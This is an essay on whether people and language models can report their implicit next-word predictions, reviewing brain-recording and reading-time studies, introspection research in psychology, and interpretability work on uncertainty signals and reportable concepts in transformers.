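Electrodes on the scalp pick up a similar effect. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the voltage dips, and it dips more for less expected words. This dip, called the N400 (N for negative), would be large if "The cat sat on the ..." ended in "Tuesday" and small if it ended in "mat". Kutas and Hillyard reported it in 1980 using senseless sentences, but brain responses also vary with much smaller differences in predictability between sensible words.

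Both the N400 and the slowing in reading come after the word, so they don't clearly show whether a reader expected "mat" in advance or simply found it easy to fit into the sentence once it was there. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, note that the N400 can reflect either process.

Reading times and brain recordings may also reflect different stages of processing. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) describes a study in which Kuribayashi and colleagues read provisional next-word predictions from the intermediate layers of language models. Predictions from early layers corresponded more closely to how long people's eyes rested on a word, and predictions from later layers to the N400. If people also refine their expectations over a few hundred milliseconds, they may have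 no single implicit distribution, and the one researchers find will depend on when they measure it.

### Brain signals before a word begins

Detecting a prediction before the word arrives would remove the ambiguity. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, tried to do this with nine epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons. They listened to a 30-minute podcast with no instruction to predict anything.

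The researchers represented each word by a vector, a list of 50 numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. For each electrode, they fitted a separate formula to predict the electrical signal from the word's vector at each of many moments, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. They tested each formula on words they had left out of the fitting. The formulas worked best 150 to 200 milliseconds after a word began, but they predicted the signal better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain constantly predicts upcoming words.

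When GPT-2 predicted the wrong word, the patients' brain signals matched the predicted word before the actual word began, and matched the word they heard afterwards. Brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word began also rose with the word's surprisal.

Shlegeris and colleagues cite accuracies of 28% for people and 36% for GPT-2, which also come from this study. The figure for people is based on guesses that online participants typed, not on the brain recordings. It is the average accuracy of single guesses, and always typing "the" would have scored 6%. The most common of the 50 guesses at each word was right about 37% of the time, which is about as accurate as GPT-2.

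Part of the gap between one person and the group may come from how people choose their guesses. Suppose each participant has the cat predictor's implicit distribution and the words occur at those rates. Someone who always types the most likely word will be right 50% of the time. Someone who types whatever comes to mind, with words coming to mind in proportion to their probabilities, will be right only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05², or about 37% of the time. Fifty people guessing this second way would still type "mat" most often, so their most common guess would be right 50% of the time. The group might also do better because its members know different things, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to separate these explanations. Either way, a single typed guess can understate what a person expects.

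### The same signal in things that can't predict

*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the early brain signals. Neighbouring words carry information about each other, so anyone who knows that the current word is "Holmes" can guess that the previous one was "Sherlock". A formula given the vector for "Holmes" can therefore predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", which is under way just before "Holmes" begins. Its predictions are better than chance even if the brain is only reacting to what it has already heard.

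For example, suppose a single number describes each word, neighbouring words' numbers correlate at 0.3, and each number correlates at 0.4 with the brain's response to its own word. If nothing else connects a word's number to the response to the word before it, those two will correlate at 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12.

Schönmann and colleagues tested the explanation by running the same analysis on things that carry the words of a story but can't predict them. They first reproduced the original effects in magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields, from three people who listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes. A word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and predicted it better when the word was the one GPT-2 ranked most likely.

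Next, the researchers replaced the brain recording at each moment with the vector of the word that the narrator was saying. If each word in "You know my methods" takes half a second, the half second before "methods" holds the vector for "my", and the half second before that holds the vector for "know". They then used the vector for "methods" to predict the earlier ones. The predictions were better than chance, and again better for predictable words. Even random vectors, which encode only the identity of each word, could predict earlier random vectors.

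The researchers then replaced the brain recording with the sound of the narrator's voice, described by its loudness and the energy in eight frequency bands. Word vectors predicted the sound before the word began, and again did so better for predictable words. Both effects can therefore occur without a listener, so neither alone is evidence of prediction.

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. They left out repeated word pairs and, in another analysis, removed from each word's vector the information it shared with the previous word's vector. The early signal survived both changes. Schönmann and colleagues found that the early signal in the audio also survives similar changes. Their version of the second correction stopped vectors from predicting earlier vectors, but not earlier sounds. The corrected vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so the formula can still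 learn which sounds usually come before it. Schönmann and colleagues got the same results with the podcast from the original study.

One reviewer asked whether picking up such dependencies is simply prediction. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a system can represent what is being said, including the dependencies, without generating any expectation. Another reviewer asked whether any sign of prediction remains after allowing for the dependencies. Schönmann and colleagues answered that this kind of analysis can't determine that, and proposed counting an early brain signal as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger than the one in the audio. In their data it wasn't, though it might be in less noisy recordings.

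The same reasoning may also explain the finding about GPT-2's wrong predictions. GPT-2 computes its prediction from the preceding words, so the predicted word's vector carries information about those words regardless of what the listener expects.

Azizpour and colleagues applied another test to the podcast recordings and about ten hours of MEG. If the brain activates a word in advance, the early signal should resemble the later response to that word. They fitted a formula to activity about 300 milliseconds after words began and applied it to earlier activity. The formula worked only in a narrow window just before the word, so most of the early signal was not the word being activated in advance. The journal *eLife* rated the evidence incomplete, partly because the brain might represent an expected word differently from a word it hears.

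None of this rules out prediction in the brain, and Schönmann and colleagues accept that the brain probably does predict. More controlled experiments also provide some evidence of early signals. Azizpour and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues in which brain activity just before a highly predictable noun revealed whether the noun was animate. But a one-second pause before the noun may have encouraged participants to guess deliberately. Knowing that a noun is animate also gives little information about the probability of any particular word.

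### Why newer models explain reading worse

Reading times can also test the stronger claim that the brain contains a hidden predictor as good as a large language model. If it did, and reading speed depended on that predictor, models that predict text better should also explain reading times better. Studies found this until about 2022, but the relationship has since reversed, according to Oh and Linzen in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. In both datasets they analysed, the fit to reading times improved as models got better at prediction, up to a point, and then worsened. Shain and colleagues similarly found that GPT-2 small explained reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

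Oh and Linzen think newer models assign high probabilities to many words that readers do not expect. Their example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ...". A model is likely to give "Tupelo" a high probability, which implies that readers should hardly slow down for it. But many readers never knew where Presley was born, or have forgotten. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was trained on as many as 15 trillion. In an analysis of reading times, readers slowed down at proper names much more than the models' probabilities predicted, and the mismatch was worse for larger models.

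Models also remember the text they are reading far better than people do. When a passage repeats an earlier one, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People guess the repeated words less accurately, and their reading doesn't speed up as much as it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Both their guesses, which are reports, and their reading times, which are not, suggest that they remember the passage less well than models do.

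Models often fit reading times better when they have less training data or limited access to earlier words. Raising the temperature also improves the fit, because it spreads probability more evenly. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which would change the cat distribution from 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to about 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.12. The improvement would make sense if people expect a general meaning more than an exact word.

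These results are evidence against the brain having a hidden predictor as good as a large model. A reader who has never learned where Presley was born can't have the answer stored anywhere in their brain. These measurements also give no reason to believe that the brain makes excellent predictions that affect neither reading speed nor reports, though someone could still argue that it does.

Oh and Linzen, however, call the existing evidence preliminary, because much of it comes from ordinary texts that don't vary the demands on memory in a controlled way. They suggest timing people as they read factual sentences and asking which of the facts they know. A poor fit between models' surprisal and reading times can also have other causes. In "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, readers slow down much more than surprisal implies, perhaps because they have to work out the grammar again.

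The good fit of GPT-2 small shows only how closely the pattern of reading times follows the model's surprisal, so people may predict less well than the model does. If every word's surprisal were twice as high for readers as for the model, the readers would be predicting much worse, but the slope b would absorb the difference and the fit would be perfect.

### Recovering a whole distribution

Reading times give good evidence that implicit expectations are graded and include words people don't volunteer. Recovering one person's full probability distribution is much harder, because each measurement concerns only the word that appeared. Finding a reader's probabilities for "mat", "floor" and "sofa" would mean showing that reader the same sentence with each ending, and the first reading would affect the next two.

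Reading speed also varies for many other reasons. If each bit of surprisal adds 5 milliseconds and other causes make reading times vary by about 100 milliseconds, distinguishing a word with probability 0.5 from one with probability 0.25 would take about 3,200 readings of each word. Researchers get that many readings by combining data from many people and many words, so their curves describe readers in general.

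Converting reading times into probabilities is also difficult because researchers usually estimate b with a language model's probabilities, which may not match the reader's. Oh and Linzen add that expecting one word makes words with related meanings easier to process. A reader who expects "sofa" might read "couch" quickly, but that speed wouldn't show how much probability the reader had given to "couch".

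## Why people have limited access to their own expectations

Reading times depend on small differences in how probable a word is, but the probabilities people state seem to reflect few of these differences. Psychologists have several explanations for such limits on self-knowledge. Most of their evidence comes from studies of choices, problem solving and memory, so applying it to next-word prediction requires care.

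### Results without the process

If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, you can answer at once, but if they ask how you came up with it, you can probably only say that it came to you. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, borrow this example from the psychologist George Miller and argue that people similarly know what they judge and choose but have little or no direct access to the process that led them there.

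In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Those who had learned this pair were later more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but almost nobody mentioned a pair when asked to explain an answer. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

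This resembles next-word prediction, since earlier words doubled the probability of a later one without people noticing. But half of the students who gave a target word would have given it anyway, so "my mother uses Tide" may often have been the right explanation. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports didn't match the real effects. For some target words, nobody reported an influence. For one, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the researchers' estimate of how many had been influenced.

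Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own responses by judging what would plausibly cause them. The best support comes from an experiment in which 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some students' copies left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Both groups gave the same wrong answer, as they would if they were inferring it from general knowledge.

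Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that such failures come from asking people for the wrong things. In their account, people can reliably report what they are paying attention to and holding in short-term memory, if they report it then or very soon afterwards. They have to infer any step that was never in short-term memory. Practice makes steps automatic, until only the final result reaches short-term memory. In a 1935 study, people solved a long series of anagrams that all scrambled the letters in the same simple way. They came to favour solutions that fitted the pattern without reporting it. When the scrambling was more complicated, and presumably took more deliberate work, they noticed the pattern.

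Ericsson and Simon also disagree with Nisbett and Wilson about a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, while people who reached it all at once did not. Nisbett and Wilson emphasise that the people who first saw a useless hint all credited it and denied that the real one had helped.

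Adults have had decades of practice at reading, so Ericsson and Simon's account implies that a reader may become aware of "mat" but not of the steps that made it more likely than "floor". It also implies that people asked for probabilities will often infer an answer instead of remembering one.

A more recent objection concerns the best-known of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and nearly all denied that position had mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that position was a cause of the decision, whereas introspection is about the decision process itself. This seems fair, and it limits how much we can learn about expectations from the experiments. A student could know that "Tide" was very likely to come to mind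 without knowing that the word "ocean" was the reason.

### Knowledge that people can't put into words

In 1967 Arthur Reber introduced a way to study what people learn without being able to explain it. He had people memorise strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules for which letters may follow which. He then told them there were rules and asked them which new strings were grammatical. They did better than chance but couldn't state the rules, and Reber concluded that they had learned them unconsciously. The review chapter *Implicit learning* gives examples from a grammar used in many later experiments, which allows MTTV and VXVRXVT but not MXVT.

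The task is a small version of learning to predict text. The grammar determines which letters can come next, much as English makes some words more likely than others, and people learn these patterns from examples. Native speakers also follow many grammatical rules that few of them could state.

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, doubt that these experiments show unconscious learning. They propose two conditions for a test of awareness. Their Information Criterion requires the test to measure the knowledge that people actually use. Their Sensitivity Criterion requires it to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much as the performance test does.

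Reber's participants may not have been using rules. Someone who remembers MTTV and VXVRXVT has never seen M followed by X, and could reject MXVT for that reason alone. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested this with ungrammatical strings made of permitted letter pairs in the wrong places. People were very poor at rejecting them, though still better than chance. In another experiment, the pairs people could consciously recognise were enough to explain their scores on the usual test.

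How much people can report also depends on how the experimenter asks. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements about isolated parts of strings could account for how well they sorted whole strings, but the rules they gave when asked to describe what they knew could not. The same person can therefore seem to have a large reporting gap or almost none, depending on whether the question supplies the fragments to be judged. The token games differ in a similar way, since players have to come up with a word in one and are shown two words in the other.

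Shanks and St. John make a similar criticism of an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues. A target appeared in one of four quadrants of a screen, and its position on every seventh trial depended on its positions on four of the previous six. People got faster over thousands of these trials and slowed down when the rule changed, but none could describe the rule or even say which four trials mattered. However, they didn't need the whole rule to get faster, because after the target appeared in a certain quadrant on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to appear in one pair of quadrants on the seventh as in the other.

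That clue is weak, though. If the quadrants within each pair are equally likely, it gives probabilities of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the average surprisal falls only from 2 bits to 1.92. Shanks and St. John say that also knowing the fourth trial helps more. Their criticism shows that people could have improved by learning fragments, but the experiment didn't test whether people were aware of these fragments.

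A condition that affects conscious and unconscious learning in opposite ways would be stronger evidence that the two are separate. Hayes and Broadbent seemed to have found one in 1988. Their participants typed attitudes such as "polite" to try to make a simulated person respond in a friendly way. The simulated person's attitude was two steps less friendly than the one typed, give or take a random step. In a harder version, the response depended on what the participant had typed one turn earlier. People could describe the easier rule accurately but not the harder one. When the rules changed, people on the harder version adapted less well. But when participants also had to produce random letters or digits, people on the easier version had more trouble adapting. Green and Shanks could not replicate this result. The rule change affected both groups about equally, with or without the extra task.

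Questions can create the awareness they are meant to measure, so asking people sooner or more often is not a simple remedy. In a study that Shanks and St. John describe, people who answered questions during learning later recognised 77% of the relationships between stimuli, compared with 18% for people who weren't questioned.

Another approach is to measure what a description leaves out. Ericsson and Simon describe a study in which Wilson had people sort examples of a concept and write down the rule they were using. A week later, the same people sorted the examples again from their written rules, and strangers sorted them from the same rules. People's second sorts matched the strangers' sorts more closely than they matched their own first sorts. People had evidently known something at first that they didn't write down, but the missing part was small, since all the sorts were quite similar.

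### Drawing samples from a distribution

Even if people have a distribution in their heads, they may only be able to draw samples from it by self-simulation and report how often "mat" comes to mind. With the cat predictor's probabilities of 0.5 for "mat", 0.3 for "floor", 0.15 for "sofa" and 0.05 for everything else, three independent samples would give these results:

| Times "mat" comes to mind | How often this happens | Stated probability of "mat" |
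|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1 |

The stated probability averages 0.5, as it should, but no single answer can equal 0.5. "Sofa" doesn't come to mind in any of the three samples 61% of the time (0.85³), and the person then gives it a probability of zero. About 16% of the time, all three samples are the same word, and the person reports being certain. If "other" again counts as one option, that word will be right only 46% of the time. With two samples, this unwarranted certainty occurs 37% of the time. The person looks badly overconfident, although the distribution they are sampling from is perfectly calibrated.

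Vul and Pashler (2008) tested the idea of sampling in *Measuring the Crowd Within*. They asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked, without warning, for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either one. If people's first guesses had already used everything they knew, averaging in another guess should only have made them worse. Averaging two guesses from the same session gave about a tenth of the benefit of averaging with another person's guess, and averaging guesses made three weeks apart gave about a third.

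These fractions also suggest a limit to the sampling account. Suppose a person's error has a fixed part, with variance F, and a part that changes with each guess, with variance C, and that different people's errors are independent. The expected squared error of a single guess is F + C. Averaging two of one's own guesses reduces it by C/2, while averaging with someone else's reduces it by (F + C)/2. The ratio of the two benefits is

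C / (F + C),

which is the share of the squared error that changes between guesses. On this simple model, only about a tenth of it changed within a session and a third over three weeks. The rest would remain however many times the person guessed again.

Sampling isn't the only explanation for the benefit. People asked for a different answer may think of new facts, and then the second guess comes from a changed distribution. Three weeks also gives people time to forget their first guess, which otherwise pulls the second towards it.

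Peter Juslin and his colleagues found further evidence by asking about the same uncertain number in two ways. People can be asked for a range that they are 80% sure contains the population of Thailand, for example, or they can be given a range and asked how likely it is to contain the right figure. They are much more overconfident when they produce the range themselves. In *The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (2007), Juslin, Winman and Hansson explain this by supposing that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all the relevant ones.

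A small sample is a fair guide to a proportion but a poor guide to a spread. If 70% of the relevant values lie inside a given range, then on average 70% of the remembered ones will too, however few there are. But the range from the lowest to the highest of n samples contains, on average, only

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

of the distribution. That is a third for two samples and a half for three. Someone would need nine samples to cover 80%. A person who thinks of three countries like Thailand and gives the range of their populations will therefore be right about half the time, even if the countries are well chosen.

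People may also give narrow intervals because wide ones aren't very useful. "Between one million and one billion" is a safe but unhelpful answer about Thailand's population. This preference for useful answers would make people look overconfident only when they choose the interval themselves, which the sampling explanation also predicts. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by rewarding people with a proper scoring rule for intervals, which would remove the reason to sacrifice accuracy for usefulness but wouldn't give anyone more samples.

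### Probabilities in movement

People may also use probabilities in movement that they can't use well in deliberate decisions. In pointing experiments by Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy, people had to touch a target quickly while avoiding an overlapping penalty area. The best place to aim depended on how widely a person's touches scattered. People shifted their aim away from the penalty area by about the most profitable amount, although few could have described their scatter in numbers.

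These experiments differ in many ways from studies of deliberate choice, so Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009) gave the same people matched versions of both in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*. People first practised pointing at a target under time pressure, which let them learn how often they missed. They then chose between pointing tasks with different payoffs, and between ordinary lotteries with matching payoffs and probabilities. In the lotteries, they acted as if small probabilities were larger than stated and large ones smaller, as people commonly do. In the pointing tasks they did the opposite, although they valued the money in much the same way in both.

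Both sets of choices in the experiment were distorted, in opposite directions, so it doesn't show that probabilities guide movement accurately while people distort the ones they read. It shows that one person can treat the same probability differently depending on where it comes from, which makes it harder to attribute everything the person does to a single implicit distribution.

The difference may come from how people learned the probabilities rather than from movement. The lottery players read them, while the people who pointed learned them from experience. People who learn about a gamble by trying it repeatedly, with no skilled movement involved, also tend to give too little weight to rare outcomes. Small samples would help explain this, since someone who tries a gamble ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 5%.

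Other evidence suggests that people's actions and reports can depend on different information. Dehaene and Naccache mention that visual illusions affect what people say they see but not necessarily how they move their hands. Reading times may likewise depend on information that people's reports don't reflect.

### A limited workspace

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processes that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use it. Some of these processes produce speech, so people can report what is in the workspace. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory in which neurons with long connections across the brain share the information.

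Some of their evidence comes from showing people faint or brief stimuli. A stimulus that a person doesn't consciously see causes a small wave of brain activity that soon dies out. When the person does see it, activity suddenly grows and spreads after about 250 milliseconds, which the researchers call ignition. A stimulus exactly at the threshold of awareness sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, and intermediate responses are rare. The workspace also has a very limited capacity. People concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit, and dealing with one stimulus can delay awareness of the next by hundreds of milliseconds.

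A distribution over thousands of words could not fit into such a workspace, since most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. If "mat" enters the workspace but "floor" and "sofa" don't, the reader can report "mat" but knows little about the other candidates. This fits well with sampling, because the reader could discover those candidates only by letting new words come to mind. But the ignition experiments tested whether people see a stimulus, so applying them to expectations about a word that hasn't appeared yet is an extrapolation.

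Limited capacity also doesn't explain why people would misstate the probability of a single word, since reporting "about half" takes no more capacity than reporting "mat". According to the theory, people have some ability to monitor their own processing, detect errors and judge what they know. The theory is therefore a better explanation of why people can't list a whole distribution than of why they would say 0.8 when their implicit probability is 0.5.

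### What people can report fairly well

The case for poor self-knowledge has weakened as methods have improved. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between real films, it was 0.57.

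Earlier studies had typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools. The difference may be partly because older work assumed everyone weighs all the attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of people did so, while the rest took shortcuts. A person who looks only at size and truthfully says so will seem to lack self-knowledge if the researcher fits the wrong model.

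About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the average correlations between reported and estimated weights were still 0.75 and 0.82. The reported weights were also close to the estimated ones in absolute terms, which a correlation doesn't measure, since someone who doubled every weight would still get a perfect score. They differed by about 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1 for homes, and by 0.21 for films.

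To test whether people were merely inferring their weights, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, whom they paid for accuracy. Although the people themselves weren't paid for accuracy, their reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did. This suggests that people had some privileged access to their weights. Observers with similar backgrounds were no more accurate than others, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that people relied on special theories about themselves, perhaps based on their age or where they lived.

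People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified their whole method, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Experts in decision-making predicted this result well for the home studies, but they greatly underestimated how well people knew the weight they had given each attribute, expecting an average correlation of 0.44.

These results are consistent with Ericsson and Simon. The choices were slow and deliberate, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they made them. Expecting "mat" takes a fraction of a second, and people normally pay no attention to it. People also had 100 choices in which to notice a stable preference for large homes, while a reader sees most sentences only once.

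More direct evidence comes from online experiments in which people rated how much they had expected simple events. They heard one of two tones and then judged which way a striped pattern was tilted. Each tone preceded one tilt 75% of the time. People took about 790 milliseconds to identify the likely tilt and 930 to identify the unlikely one. Their ratings helped explain their speed even after allowing for how often each tilt had followed the tone. The ratings therefore contained information about people's expectations. But the frequencies also helped explain speed after allowing for the ratings, so people may have learned something they didn't report.

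Neither result is conclusive. People gave each rating after responding, so someone who noticed they had been slow might have inferred that the pattern was unexpected. In another version, people rated the probabilities of different events only at the end, which makes that inference less likely, and the results for speed were similar. The part that the ratings missed might also reflect careless use of the rating scale more than a lack of access. Shanks and St. John raised this problem of sensitivity about grammar learning.

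### Training with feedback

Feedback can improve the probabilities people state. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. Weather forecasters, who regularly find out whether it rained, give well-calibrated probabilities of rain.

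Such quick progress suggests that people were mainly learning to use the scale. Suppose someone is right 75% of the time when they feel "90% sure". Once they learn to say "75%" instead, they are calibrated without knowing any more about their expectations. This could also explain why the skill transfers poorly, since the right correction for one kind of question may be wrong for another.

Relabelling of this kind never changes which of two words a person considers more likely. If training gave people better access to their expectations, they should start to give different probabilities to words they used to rate the same, and those differences should match how often the words appear. The long practice sessions in the token-guessing game couldn't reveal this change, because players guessed words and never stated probabilities. Testing for it would take many rounds of the two-token game with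 feedback, and a check on whether players start to be right more often when they choose 99% than when they choose 90%.

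## How a language model's internal states can reach its words

Researchers can read and change every activation in a language model, so they can check which internal states affect what the model says about itself. Psychologists can only infer how a person's expectation becomes a report.

### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Before the first layer, the list contains little more than the token's identity. Each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

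Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the". At the position of the last word, the top layer gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3, and so on. The software draws one token, say "floor", and feeds only that token back in as the next input. That input would be the same if the probability of "floor" had been 0.9 or 0.01.

The next step can also use information from earlier positions, which components called attention heads copy to the current position in each layer. A head in layer 20 can read what layers 1 to 19 produced at every earlier position, which leaves much of the computation behind the prediction of "floor" available. Information can travel this way even before training. In the untrained networks that Rubin and colleagues tested, a classifier picked the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list of sentences and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later, compared with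 about 11% without an alteration.

The architecture implies a limit on self-reports, although this is a deduction, not an experimental result. No layer can use what a higher layer produced at an earlier position. In a model with 64 layers, 54 layers can use a state that forms in layer 10 to produce a report, but only two can use a state that forms in layer 62, and none can use the final probabilities. So a model that later reports 0.5 for "mat" must have used an earlier trace of the prediction, recomputed it, or inferred the number from general knowledge.

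The limit may rarely matter if useful traces form early. It also can't explain every failure to report. OLMo 3 32B was much worse at locating an altered sentence when Rubin and colleagues made the alteration six layers deeper, even though nearly all of its 64 layers came after the alteration at either depth.

### What imitation rewards

Even if a model has a route from an internal state to a report, training may not encourage it to use that route. Suppose a forum post reads "I'm about 70% sure the shop closes at six". A model in training gets the lowest penalty by predicting the number the poster wrote. The model's own confidence about the shop helps it predict that number only if the poster was about equally confident.

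*Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, a blog post, generalises this argument. When training text calls for an introspective answer, training almost always rewards the answer in the text rather than one based on what the model could observe in itself. A model that could introspect might therefore learn not to do so when asked. As an example, the post cites models' plausible but wrong answers when asked how many tokens are in a sentence, even though they receive all text as tokens. One commenter doubted that models have an exact count, since little in training requires one. If they don't, their wrong answers don't tell us much about whether they can access information they do have.

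Human text is full of introspection. People write diaries and explain how they solved a problem or how sure they are of a memory. One reply to the argument is that a model might learn to predict such passages by developing similar abilities and applying them to itself, but to predict them it only needs to know how people describe their thoughts. If a model adds numbers by an unusual method, the most likely continuation of "I added them by" is still the method people learn at school. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier research in which a model's account of how it did addition bore little relation to the method it used.

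Later stages of training may change the incentives. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results instead of for matching a text. The blog post suggests that a model could then benefit from noticing that it doesn't know an answer and saying so rather than giving a wrong one. Such training might produce only the narrow skill that earns the reward, without any general access to internal states. These arguments are about what training encourages, so they don't establish what a particular model has learned.

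### Internal signals of uncertainty and surprise

A model could usefully report how uncertain it is about the next token without reporting its whole distribution. The distribution's entropy measures this uncertainty. It is 1.65 bits for the cat distribution and zero when a model is certain of the next token.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for internal traces of this quantity in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They grouped activations from layer 21 by the entropy of the upcoming prediction and averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve, as did the averages when activations were grouped by the surprisal of the most recent token. A summary of the model's uncertainty therefore exists by layer 21, before most of the layers have run.

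However, the model seems to make little use of its entropy signal. When Asvin G. and Lindsey moved activations along the entropy curve, the model's predictions barely became more or less certain. Moving them along the surprise curve did have an effect, with more surprise leading to higher entropy. Real tokens showed a similar pattern. If S is the surprisal of a token, H the entropy before it and ΔH the change in entropy after it, then approximately

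ΔH/H = a × (S − H)/H + β.

Suppose a is 0.5 and β is 0 (made-up values). If the text continues with "sofa", S is 2.74 bits and entropy rises by about 33%, from 1.65 to 2.19 bits. If it continues with "mat", S is 1 bit and entropy falls by about 20%. In a chat, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token no more surprising than expected.

Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested whether the model's reports use the surprise signal. They asked the model open questions, such as to think of a food, and sometimes wrote the start of its answer themselves, for example "Haggis is". The model then had to report whether someone else had written the start. When someone had, it gave the correct answer a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five topics they tested most closely.

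The model seems to have made this report by comparing the answer, "haggis", with a plan it had formed while reading the question, rather than by using the surprise signal that such an unexpected word should produce. When the researchers replaced the stored information about the open question with information from a question about haggis, the probability that the model reported interference fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The part of this replacement along the entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the report, and the rest had the full effect.

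The model contained a signal of surprise that influenced its predictions, but its report was based on something else. This is good evidence that using a signal and reporting it can depend on separate mechanisms. However, the evidence comes from one fairly old model that was asked who wrote some text. The model might use the signal more if asked directly about its uncertainty.

### Finding the concepts a model can report

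Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to an activation would affect the top layer, both at the same position and at every later one. They averaged these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gave a matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

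lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's usual matrix for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into values that add up to 1. The result is a ranking of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts matters because an activation can lead to a word in one text for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

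The lens gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the model's activation space. Usually only about 25 of these directions are active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can form. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens ranked "soccer" highly, and the model said "soccer". When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby". They also split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the part inside the J-space brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with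 only 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

### Why these concepts aren't the next-token prediction

The J-space differs from the implicit distribution. Although the lens ranks words the model might say, the contents of the J-space often have nothing to do with the next token. In one test, the model copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in many layers. It switched to "edly", the token that came next, only in the last few layers.

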